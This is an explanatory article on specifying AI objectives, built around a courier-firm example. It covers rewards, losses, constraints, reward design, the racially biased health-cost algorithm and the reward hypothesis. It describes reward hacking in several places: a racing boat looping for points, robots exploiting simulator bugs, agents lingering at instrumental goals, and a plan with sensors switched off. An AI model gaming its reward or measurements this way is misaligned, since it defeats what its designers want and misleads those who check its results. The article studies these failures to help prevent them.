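# Writing an AI system's objective: rewards, costs, losses and constraints, how they are pursued, and how errors in them are found

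## The stages between an intention and a system's behaviour

In artificial intelligence, an objective is the formal statement of what a system should achieve. A designer writes it as a number to maximise, a number to minimise, a requirement to meet, or a mixture of these, and a computer procedure then searches for behaviour that does well on it. Delivery schedules, spam filters, chess programs and chatbots all rely on some version of this. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) uses the word "specification" for conveying to a machine learning system what its designers want from it. This is sometimes easy. For example, a designer can describe the right answer exactly when the task is to pick out the tiles with a traffic light in a CAPTCHA, the picture test websites use to keep bots out. More often, the designer has to settle for something simpler than what they want.

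The true objective is what the designers want, which hardly anyone writes down in full. A proxy is the measurable or learned quantity used in its place. Misspecification is a difference between the objective in use and the true objective that changes which behaviour ranks best. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define it more broadly, as any change in the ranking, even far down the list. Those lower changes matter for procedures that do not always take the top option. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy in a way that does badly on the true objective. One of Rudner and Toner's examples is a boat in a racing video game that looped endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly catching fire, because looping earned more points than finishing the race.

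### A courier firm with four plans

A courier firm wants quick deliveries and safe driving. It can measure how long deliveries take, and sensors in the vans record hard braking, which the firm treats as a sign of dangerous driving. Its drivers could follow any of four plans.

| Plan | Delivery minutes | Recorded hard-braking events | Actual hard-braking events | Share of drivers' present use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
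| A | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| B | 44 | 4 | 4 | 30% |
| C | 50 | 0 | 0 | 19% |
| D | 28 | 0 | 14 | 1% |

In plan D the sensors are off. Nobody at the firm thought of this possibility when they decided what to record, although drivers already work this way 1% of the time. The firm sees the columns for minutes and recorded events, but not the one for actual events. Later calculations use the numbers in this table.

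### Rewards, costs, losses, constraints

A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. It is written a = π(s), where s is the situation, a is the action and π is the policy. Each of the firm's plans is a policy because it determines which street to take and how fast to drive, wherever the van is.

A reward is a number r(s, a) for a step or outcome, to be made large in total. A cost is a number to be made small, and it is a reward with the sign reversed:

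c(s, a) = −r(s, a)

Suppose one street takes 12 minutes and another takes 15. The first is better by 3 whether we minimise a cost (12 against 15) or maximise a reward (−12 against −15). Which form people use depends on the habits of their field. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that control theorists write costs where researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of learning by trial and error from rewards) write rewards. Rudner and Toner treat "objective function", "cost function", "loss function" and "reward function" as roughly equivalent, with the reward function being the one that people maximise.

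The equivalence is only rough because a loss usually measures something narrower. It is a number for how wrong a model's output is on an example, averaged over data:

L(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x is an input, y the right answer, f(x) the model's output and ℓ the measure of error. Say the firm trains a model to predict delivery times. The model predicts 28, 35 and 50 minutes for three deliveries that took 30, 35 and 44. The errors are 2, 0 and 6 minutes. If the firm uses squared error, the loss is the average of 4, 0 and 36, which is 40/3, or about 13.3.

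Someone had to know the right answers to compute that number. A reward does not require this, as Barto stresses in his history of the field in *Reinforcement Learning* (2019). He compares the source of a reward to a film critic, who can dislike a film without knowing how to make a better one. The critic need not even have seen the film, and could judge it by its effect on somebody else. Rewards can therefore be used where nobody can write out the correct action, and the person who gives the reward may know very little about how the system earned it.

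A constraint is a requirement with a stated level, which an acceptable solution must meet whatever its score. If H(π) is the number of hard-braking events under policy π, the firm might demand

H(π) ≤ k

and reject every plan above k, however fast. A penalty is softer. It adds a weighted term to the objective, to discourage something without forbidding it. With C(π) for delivery minutes and w for the weight, the firm would look for the plan with the smallest value of

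C(π) + w × H(π)

At w = 2, one braking event counts as much as two extra minutes, so a rough driver can still be chosen if he saves enough time. Training often uses a formula like this. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, write a general learning problem as a term for performance on the data plus a weighted term that favours simpler or more robust models.

### Decisions that follow one another

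Most jobs involve many decisions, and the early ones change what is possible later. The usual mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the present state includes all the information about the past that is relevant to what happens next. For a van, the state might be its position, the time of day and the parcels still on board. If the decision-maker sees only part of the state, as the firm does when the sensors are off, the process is "partially observable", and finding the best policy is far harder.

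The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, a procedure compares policies by their expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end (given γ below 1 and bounded rewards), and it favours getting things done sooner. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 today if it arrives after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Murphy also describes a row of squares with a reward at one end, where at γ = 1 stepping towards the goal and stepping away from it can score the same, because the system can always turn round and reach the goal later. Another way to interpret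 1 − γ is as the chance that everything stops at the next step. With steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 then corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead. Although γ looks like a technical setting, it is part of the objective, so choosing it carelessly changes the goal.

### Where the forms came from

Control engineers write objectives as costs. *The communities of sequential decision problems* traces optimal control, the study of how to steer a machine or process at the least cost, to Hamilton and Jacobi in the 1800s. They introduced a recursive equation that Richard Bellman developed further in the 1950s. Bellman's version works backwards. It defines the value of a state as the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Solving problems this way is called dynamic programming. Powell writes in *Notational conflicts in the RL literature* that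 the states, actions and rewards in today's textbooks follow Bellman's notation. Other authors keep the older symbols of optimal control, so two books on the same subject can look unrelated.

Losses come from statistical decision theory. In the 1940s Abraham Wald treated each estimate or test as a decision with a loss attached, and compared rules by their average loss. In the same decade John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices between gambles obey four axioms, the person chooses as though maximising the expected value of a utility, a number for how good each outcome is. The size of that number means little by itself. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the preferences unchanged.

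In 1956, Herbert Simon proposed satisficing, which means accepting an option that reaches a set level instead of looking for the best one. Abel and Ho list satisficing and constrained decision processes among the ways of stating a goal that can express more than an ordinary reward on states can. They attribute part of the appeal of ordinary rewards to convenience, since dynamic programming works on them.

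The idea of rewards also comes from psychology. Barto traces the basic principle of reinforcement learning to the law of effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated in 1911. Under this law, an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response that is followed by satisfaction. Alan Turing sketched a machine with pleasure and pain signals in 1948, and Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated learning from rewards on a digital computer in 1954. A few years later, Arthur Samuel's checkers program used a measure of piece advantage to improve its play. Piece advantage was a good proxy for winning because the two are closely correlated.

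The psychological and engineering lines of research came together when Chris Watkins asked what would happen to Bellman's method if the learner did not know the probabilities in advance. He recalls in Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025* that he pictured a small animal living inside a Markov decision process, seeing one state at a time, and wondered how much it would have to remember to find the best policy. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented reinforcement learning to control engineers as a direct method of adaptive optimal control.

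### From what people want to what the system does

Between the wish and the behaviour there are six stages, and something different can go wrong at each.

1. The intention is what people want, here quick deliveries and safe roads. They may not have decided how much of one they would give up for the other.
2. The measured quantities are delivery minutes and recorded braking events. A record can miss the thing that matters, or stop tracking it.
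3. The formal function turns the measurements into a score or a limit. It can rank plans in an order that the firm would reject, even when every measurement is accurate.
4. The code or learned model computes that function. Code can contain a bug, such as a reversed sign, and a model can give wrong scores for cases unlike its training data.
5. The search procedure looks for a policy that scores well. It can stop at a poor one.
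6. The behaviour in use is what happens on real roads. Conditions there can differ from those in which the firm tested the policy.

Rudner and Toner use only three levels: the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer builds in) and the revealed specification (what the system then does). Their example is a robot that must move a mug without breaking anything. The designer builds in a term for keeping its distance from other objects, and penalties for slowness and for putting the mug in the wrong place. The robot's behaviour then shows how well the design specification substitutes for the ideal one.

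Three levels are enough for noticing a problem but rather coarse for fixing it. Rudner and Toner also describe simulated robots that "wiggled" up walls by exploiting bugs in the simulator, and an Amazon tool that rated job applicants' CVs after training on those of people the company had already hired. The tool gave lower ratings to CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Both are specification problems in Rudner and Toner's sense, but debugging could fix the simulator and would not have shown Amazon that its past hiring was a bad thing to learn from. Researchers disagree about which stage is at fault in particular cases.

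They also differ on how much careful specification can help. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) assumes that people could write down their own preferences, given enough time. With almost no time, a designer cannot tell which of several candidate functions is right, and the paper represents that doubt as a probability distribution over them. Maier and colleagues hold that capturing a developer's intent perfectly in a formula is impossible in practice. Nobody has measured either claim. Lack of time seems to describe one of the courier firm's difficulties fairly well, since a manager could work out how many minutes a braking event is worth. It fits plan D less well, because another week of thought would not guarantee that anyone remembered the sensors.

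Training can add error even when the function is good. Maier and colleagues split the shortfall of a trained model into three parts. As an invented example, suppose that no predictor of the firm's delivery times could get below a loss of 5 on real deliveries, and that the best one of the chosen type reaches 7. The difference of 2 is approximation error. The predictor that best fits the firm's limited past data has a loss of 10 on real deliveries, which adds 3 of estimation error. Training stops before reaching that predictor, at a loss of 11, which adds 1 of optimisation error. Maier and colleagues give each part as zero or more, which is right for approximation and estimation error. But optimisation error measured this way can be negative, because a model whose training stops early sometimes does better on new cases than one that fits the old data as closely as possible.

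The search can also fail because it gets too little feedback. Murphy describes tasks with a sparse reward, which is zero for almost every state and action, so a procedure may try things for a long time before it gets any sign that it is getting closer. The search may also miss a bad plan that has a high score. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes the related point that a defect in the criterion is not enough to predict that the system will choose the policy that exploits it.

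Maier and colleagues illustrate how a system can fail in use with an image model that learned to recognise insects from natural photographs. The model came to associate foliage with insects, because nothing in the training pictures required it to distinguish the two, and it could fail when an insect appeared against another background. A system can also change the conditions it works in. When a recommendation system's suggestions alter what people like, the data its designers collected at the start no longer describe its users.

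## Choosing what to measure

A designer who knows roughly what they want still has to choose quantities to represent it. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives people who are not experts in reinforcement learning a procedure for turning an ordinary-language description of a task into a reward function. The designer works out the objectives and how to measure them, chooses which measurements to keep, and decides how much weight to give each one.

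### From aims to measurements

The designer lists every aim they can think of and asks why each one matters. The answers bring up further aims, and the designer keeps asking until the list consists of things that matter for their own sake, which Shi and Knox call fundamental objectives. They take the approach from Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst who argued in 1992 that people should work out what they value before looking at their options. In their example of a car trip, avoiding traffic and construction matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls matters because it saves money. Driving safely and smoothly matters because it reduces collisions and passenger discomfort.

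The designer then finds one or more outcome variables (things that can be measured) for each fundamental objective. Trip time in seconds and trip cost in dollars are straightforward. Shi and Knox suggest a satisfaction rating for discomfort, and peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) for collisions. Jerk can mislead, because it is high when a driver brakes hard for a child and low when a car rolls slowly into a cyclist.

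Shi and Knox assume that some set of measurable variables captures each fundamental objective, and suggest redefining the objective if none does. This assumes away much of the difficulty, but they offer some remedies. If an objective has no measurable proxy, the designer can split it into more concrete parts. If the system could game a proxy, the designer can use several at once, so that the system can score well on all of them only by behaving much as the designer wanted.

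### Which measurements to keep

The list of candidates is usually too long, and measuring things costs money. Shi and Knox shorten the list by drawing a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. They reason that if you know the causes, you need not also measure the effect. A chosen set covers a variable if the variable is in the set, or if it has causes in the graph and the set covers all its direct causes.

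Suppose the courier firm considers five variables, with invented costs in thousands of pounds a year.

| Variable | Direct causes in the graph | Cost of recording |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels per shift | none | 2 |
| Traffic | none | 6 |
| Hard-braking events | parcels per shift, traffic | 3 |
| Damaged parcels | hard-braking events | 5 |
| Delivery minutes | parcels per shift, traffic | 1 |

The firm wants to account for damaged parcels and delivery minutes. Recording both directly costs 6. Recording parcels per shift and traffic accounts for everything else, but costs 8. The cheapest option is to record hard braking and delivery minutes, which costs 4. Hard braking can stand in for damaged parcels because it is the only direct cause of damage in the graph.

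With five variables, we can check the options by hand. For larger graphs, we can use Shi and Knox's proof that a set of variables is a cover exactly when it blocks every causal path from a root cause to a variable the designer wants to account for. Finding the cheapest cover is therefore a "minimum cut" problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly. It is like finding the cheapest pipes to close so that no water gets from the springs to the houses. When the costs or some of the causal links are unknown, Shi and Knox suggest starting with the variables that matter and replacing expensive ones with cheaper variables that cause them, until the total cost fits the budget.

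All of this depends on the graph being correct. Suppose the firm left out careless packing, which also damages parcels and would cost 4 to record. Once packing is added to the graph, braking and minutes no longer cover damage, because packing affects damage by a path that doesn't go through braking. Recording packing as well would bring the cost to 8, so the best choice is to record damage and minutes directly for 6. The algorithm can't detect the omission, because it finds the cheapest cover of whatever graph it receives.

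The graph also cannot contain loops. In Shi and Knox's example, trip time and collisions affect each other, so the designer has to remove one of the arrows. Shi and Knox suggest keeping the arrow that starts from whichever can be measured first. The graph doesn't show how strongly a cause acts, either. If only violent braking causes damage, a count of braking events is a poor substitute for a count of broken parcels, even though the first covers the second.

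### Weights from questions

Shi and Knox combine the remaining variables x₁ to xₙ into a weighted sum:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The formula is linear because linear formulas are easy to interpret and because the method for finding the weights needs one. If something matters in a non-linear way, the designer has to build that into a variable, for example by counting only the minutes after the promised delivery time.

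The weights come from asking someone to choose between invented outcomes, two at a time. Suppose the firm keeps delivery minutes and braking events as its measures, and knows only that w, the number of minutes one braking event is worth in the penalty formula, is between 0 and 8. The manager compares a 40-minute trip with one braking event to a 44-minute trip with none, and prefers the calmer trip, so w is at least 4. When the calm trip takes 46 minutes, the manager prefers the 40-minute trip, so w is at most 6. The manager also prefers the 40-minute trip when the calm one takes 45 minutes, which leaves a range of 4 to 5. Each answer halves the range, and after ten questions it would be less than 0.01 wide.

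With more variables, the possible weights form a region in several dimensions, and each answer rules out the part on one side of a flat boundary. The method finds a point near the middle of the remaining region and constructs a pair of outcomes whose boundary passes through it. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of variables, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will accept. Because the outcomes are invented, the designer can round the numbers or move them closer to familiar cases, which helps people who find strange hypotheticals hard to judge.

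The method also assumes that the answers are consistent. Suppose the manager's real figure is 4.5 but he answers the first question wrongly, which narrows the range to 0 to 4. Every later question falls inside that range, so even if he answers the rest correctly, the result is about 4. The method never asks the same thing twice, so answers can't conflict. Shi and Knox list this as a benefit, but it also means that no contradiction can reveal the mistake.

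Shi and Knox prove that the covering step finds the minimum-cost set, and their upper limit on the number of questions comes from earlier work on optimisation. They report no experiments. They did not train an agent on a reward built this way or try the questions on people, so their claim that the procedure reduces reward hacking so far rests only on argument.

### Rewarding the means

Asking why an aim matters is meant to separate ends from means, but the covering step can bring means back in, as it did when the firm counted hard braking instead of broken parcels. Shi and Knox also allow extra reward terms from further up the graph when a system gets too little feedback to learn from. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how bad the results of rewarding a means can be.

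The example is a Markov decision process with three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". In the common state the reward is 0, and a system that chooses to move has a small probability ε at each step of reaching the instrumental goal, which is only a means to the terminal goal. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. From there the system can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which people want for its own sake and which has a large reward M. The system then returns to the common state.

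Take M = 20 and ε = 1/15. A system that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state for each step at the means and each step at the end. Its average reward is

(15 × 0 − 1 + 20) / 17 = 1.12 per step

This is the best possible result. The worst is to go to the means and stay there, at −1 per step.

Now suppose the designer gives the means a reward of m instead of −1, to encourage progress. Going round earns (m + 20)/17 per step, and staying at the means earns m. Staying is better when m is above 20/16, or 1.25. In general, as Marklund and colleagues derive in the appendix to their extended version, the threshold is εM/(1 + ε). It falls as the wait gets longer:

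| Average steps in the common state (1/ε) | True average reward for going round | Reward on the means above which staying scores better |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The system receives the end's reward of 20 only once per trip, and it spends most of the trip waiting. It receives the means' smaller reward on every step for as long as it stays. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with m = M/20, which is 1 here. That reward is too small to change the system's behaviour at ε = 1/15 but more than large enough at ε = 1/30.

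People tend to reward a means because it has a high value, which is the reward the system can expect from there on. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the value of the means is 16.8 above that of the common state, and the value of the end is 18.9 above it. The two values are close because the end is only one step from the means. Under a reward function that is 87% true reward and 13% value, staying is already the best policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any share of value above some fixed level, however small, there are an M large enough and an ε small enough that the highest-scoring policy is the worst one by the true reward.

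In chess, it is easy to tell a goal from the means to it. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives a reward of 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to every other position, so keeping the queen counts only as far as it helps to win. The distinction is harder to see in human choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that wrongly assumes the person likes vegetables will cook more of them, when the person would have been happier with a healthier ice cream. A reward model fitted to people's choices can likewise reward a means as if it were a goal.

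The real cases come mostly from games and simulations. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal without arriving. The boat that looped in the harbour is similar. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the game using a reward learned from human judgements, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that is rewarded when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. Patients who recover stop coming, so the therapist could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely than by curing them.

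The proof covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the rewarding states are hard to revisit and the system can linger in valuable but unrewarding states, but they leave a general theorem to future work. They also think their definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real settings.

Rewarding progress can still be worthwhile because it speeds up learning. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safe way to do it. The designer assigns each state a number, and the bonus for a step is the change in that number. Without discounting, a system that earns 5 for reaching an intermediate state loses 5 when it leaves and gets nothing extra for staying. Over a long run the bonuses cancel out, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

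### Health-care spending as a proxy for need

A designer can also measure the wrong thing even if no system exploits the mistake. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-documented case. American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. The tool in the study predicted each patient's costs for the following year, and the health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need.

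Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes, which outside researchers rarely get. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol other patients above the 55th.

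The score predicted cost quite well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Blood pressure readings and blood tests also showed that Black patients were sicker. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, to discrimination, and to lower trust in doctors. The software did not use race as an input, but the difference was already in the spending. A simulation swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically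 from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new predictors, changing only the label (the quantity to predict). The table describes the patients each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
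| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of the three would look reasonable on its own, and each predicts the other two fairly well, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. Doctors corrected only a little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the health system had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

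The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. On 25 October 2019, two New York officials wrote to UnitedHealth Group, telling it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*). They called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not" (Fierce Healthcare, *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*).

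The software's objective left out access to care. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) recommends drawing the causal graph even when nobody has measured one of its variables, and working out how that variable could affect the rest. Here, need and access both affect spending. Shi and Knox's covering rule would have ruled out spending as a substitute for need, because it lets a cause cover its effect but not the reverse. Need is hard to observe, though. A count of chronic conditions is a better label, but it also depends on access, since a patient who never sees a doctor gets no diagnosis, so it probably still understates need for some people.

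More data of the same kind would not have helped. Adding each patient's distance from a hospital as an input might improve a model's predictions of spending while making it a worse guide to need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies how the choice of inputs matters in the same programmes when the label is biased. Comparing candidate labels may take less data than one would expect. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three labels from 1,024 patient records. This comparison only works if someone has already thought of a better label and collected it.

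### A record that drivers can influence

Spending was a distorted measure of need from the start, and comparing it with patients' health was enough to show this. The courier firm's braking record would pass a similar check. With the drivers' present habits, the vans brake hard 6.34 times on average, and the sensors record 6.2 of these events, or about 98%.

Now the firm starts to pay drivers by their score. Plan D, with the sensors off, pays the most. If every driver adopts it, the record shows 0 events when there are actually 14. The sensors are as accurate as before whenever they are on, but the old check was based on drivers who mostly had no reason to turn them off. Optimising for a high score favours plans where the record differs from what happens on the road.

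Better weights cannot fix this. Plan D has no braking events in the recorded figures, so it scores 28 minutes whatever an event is worth. No other plan scores below 30 on those figures, so D always looks best. If the manager's answers imply that an event is worth 4.5 minutes, the scores on the actual figures are 50 for plan C, 62 for B, 75 for A and 91 for D, which makes D the worst of the four.

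Part of the firm's mistake is treating a missing reading as zero events. It could record how long each sensor was off and leave the braking figure blank for that time. It could also add a measurement that drivers do not control, such as customers' reports of damaged parcels, although those reports would miss dangerous driving that left the parcels intact.

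## Combining goals into a single reward or utility

Suppose the courier firm has fixed its sensors so that plan D is no longer possible. It still has to choose between plans A, B and C using its penalty formula, minutes + w × braking events.

| w | A (30 minutes, 10 events) | B (44 minutes, 4 events) | C (50 minutes, 0 events) | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 48 | 50 | A |
| 1.5 | 45 | 50 | 50 | A |
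| 2 | 50 | 52 | 50 | A and C |
| 2.5 | 55 | 54 | 50 | C |
| 4.5 | 75 | 62 | 50 | C |

Plan A wins when w is below 2, and C wins when w is above 2. B beats C only if w is below 1.5 and beats A only if w is above 2.33, so no value of w makes B win. Moving from A to C adds 20 minutes and removes 10 events, or 2 minutes per event. At that rate, a plan with 4 events, like B, would take 42 minutes, but B takes 44. If B took 41 minutes, it would win for any w between 1.83 and 2.25.

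A firm that cares only about long-run averages has no reason to want B, because using A on 40% of days and C on the rest gives 4 events and 42 minutes. But if the firm thinks a few hard stops in a day are normal and ten are alarming, it could square the daily number of events and use minutes + 0.2 × events² as the score. A and C then score 50 and B scores 47.2, so B has the lowest score and is the best option, although it is not the best under any weighted sum of the two totals. More goals can be expressed as a single number than as a sum of rewards.

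### The reward hypothesis and four axioms

Much of reinforcement learning assumes the "reward hypothesis", which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Richard Sutton proposed it in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out which goals the hypothesis holds for. It describes a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point onwards, the lottery it leads to is always preferable.

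They begin with von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Here A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, A ~ B means that the two are equally good, and pA + (1 − p)B is a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise.

1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Someone offered tea or coffee can prefer one or not mind which, but can't reply that the two are impossible to compare.
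2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who would rather take the train than the bus, and the bus than walk, would also rather take the train than walk.
3. Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p between 0 and 1. If you prefer soup to salad, you also prefer a 30% chance of soup to a 30% chance of salad when you will otherwise get pasta.
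4. Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some p for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Suppose you prefer a fast train to a slow one, and either to being stranded. Then there is some risk of being stranded at which you no longer care whether you try for the fast train or take the slow one.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility u whose expected value ranks every lottery in the preferred order.

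Transitivity can fail for a group even when each member is consistent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three responses, where two thirds of the pooled judgements favour the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Three people with the rankings 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 produce this pattern. Reward models commonly treat the difference between two responses' rewards as the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. The differences between the first and second, the second and third, and the third and first would then each have to be ln 2, or about 0.69, for a total of 2.08. But these three differences add up to 0 whatever the rewards are, so no reward fits.

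Maurice Allais published a famous counterexample to independence in 1953. In a common version, people choose between £1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many prefer the certain million. People then choose between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million, and many of those who preferred the certain million now prefer the chance of £5 million. The second problem differs from the first only by replacing an 89% chance of £1 million, which both options shared, with an 89% chance of nothing, so independence requires anyone who preferred the certain million to prefer the 11% chance of £1 million.

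*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) takes this as a sign that the axiom excludes risk-sensitive goals, but the axiom allows some of them. Someone whose utility rises more and more slowly with money, so that a second million benefits them less than the first, can be cautious about money and still satisfy independence. Bowling and colleagues argue that human inconsistency doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a person's goal is different from how they behave when pursuing it.

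### A fifth axiom for rewards at each step

The four axioms give a utility for a whole history. This utility can easily be split into rewards if each reward may depend on everything that came before. The reward for a step t after a history h is then u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t is the history with t added at the end. These differences add up to the utility of the whole history. However, the system, or whoever gives the rewards, may have to remember the whole history.

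A Markov reward depends only on the latest step. For this Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take any two futures A and B and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom is that this multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the step but not on the futures. Written with preferences alone, it is

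[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

If we replace each lottery by its expected utility and rearrange, we get

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Now let B be the empty history, in which nothing more happens, and give it a utility of 0. Call the utility of the step on its own r(t). For any history h, the equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

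Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward and discount exist if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. The formula has the same form as the Bellman equation.

Wanting the shortest total travel time satisfies the fifth axiom. Suppose one route takes 30 minutes and another takes 40, and the driver may first stop for 5 minutes to buy fuel. With the stop, the routes take 35 and 45 minutes, so the difference is still 10. For this stop, γ(t) = 1 and r(t) = −5. If a coin flip decides the route, adding the stop before only the short route or only the long one gives the same average of 37.5 minutes, so the driver is indifferent between the two.

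A preference for variety does not satisfy this condition. Suppose the firm has a red van and a blue van, with one round in the morning and another in the afternoon. It wants each van to go out once a day so that neither battery goes flat, so in the afternoon it prefers whichever van did not go out that morning. But adding a step before two futures can only shrink the difference between them or leave it unchanged. It can't reverse which one is preferred, so no γ(t) works for both mornings.

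### When no reward picks out the acceptable policies

The vans are a version of a small example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). The paper's example has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it chooses each action in exactly one state. Suppose the system's only input is whether it is morning or afternoon. Let the rewards for red and blue be m₁ and m₂ in the morning, and n₁ and n₂ in the afternoon.

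| Morning | Afternoon | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | No | m₁ + n₁ |
| Red | Blue | Yes | m₁ + n₂ |
| Blue | Red | Yes | m₂ + n₁ |
| Blue | Blue | No | m₂ + n₂ |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to m₁ + m₂ + n₁ + n₂, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting the afternoon doesn't change this.

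If the firm also accepts using the red van twice, a reward of 1 each time the red van goes out gives the three acceptable policies totals of 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one 0. Every acceptable policy then scores higher than the unacceptable one, but no reward can make the three equally good without making the unacceptable one just as good. Abel and colleagues therefore distinguish between requiring acceptable policies to be equally good and only requiring them to be better than the rest.

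Their other examples include a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also describe an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It calculates how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, which makes the policy's value a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. It then looks for rewards that give the acceptable policies a higher value than every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in a single action. This is a linear program, which the algorithm solves in polynomial time.

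Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, using 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Random sets aren't much like the goals people have, so these shares are weak evidence of how often a designer would run into the problem.

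In another experiment, a simulated robot on a 4 × 3 grid had to reach a flag without falling into a fire, and slipped sideways with a probability of 0.35. Two very cautious policies were acceptable. Under both, when the robot was next to the fire, it chose a safe direction and waited for a slip to carry it forward. Over 50 runs, the robot quickly learned one of these policies using a reward from the algorithm. The usual reward of 1 for the flag and −1 for the fire did not express this degree of caution and led to slightly different behaviour, even though it looks like a plain statement of the goal.

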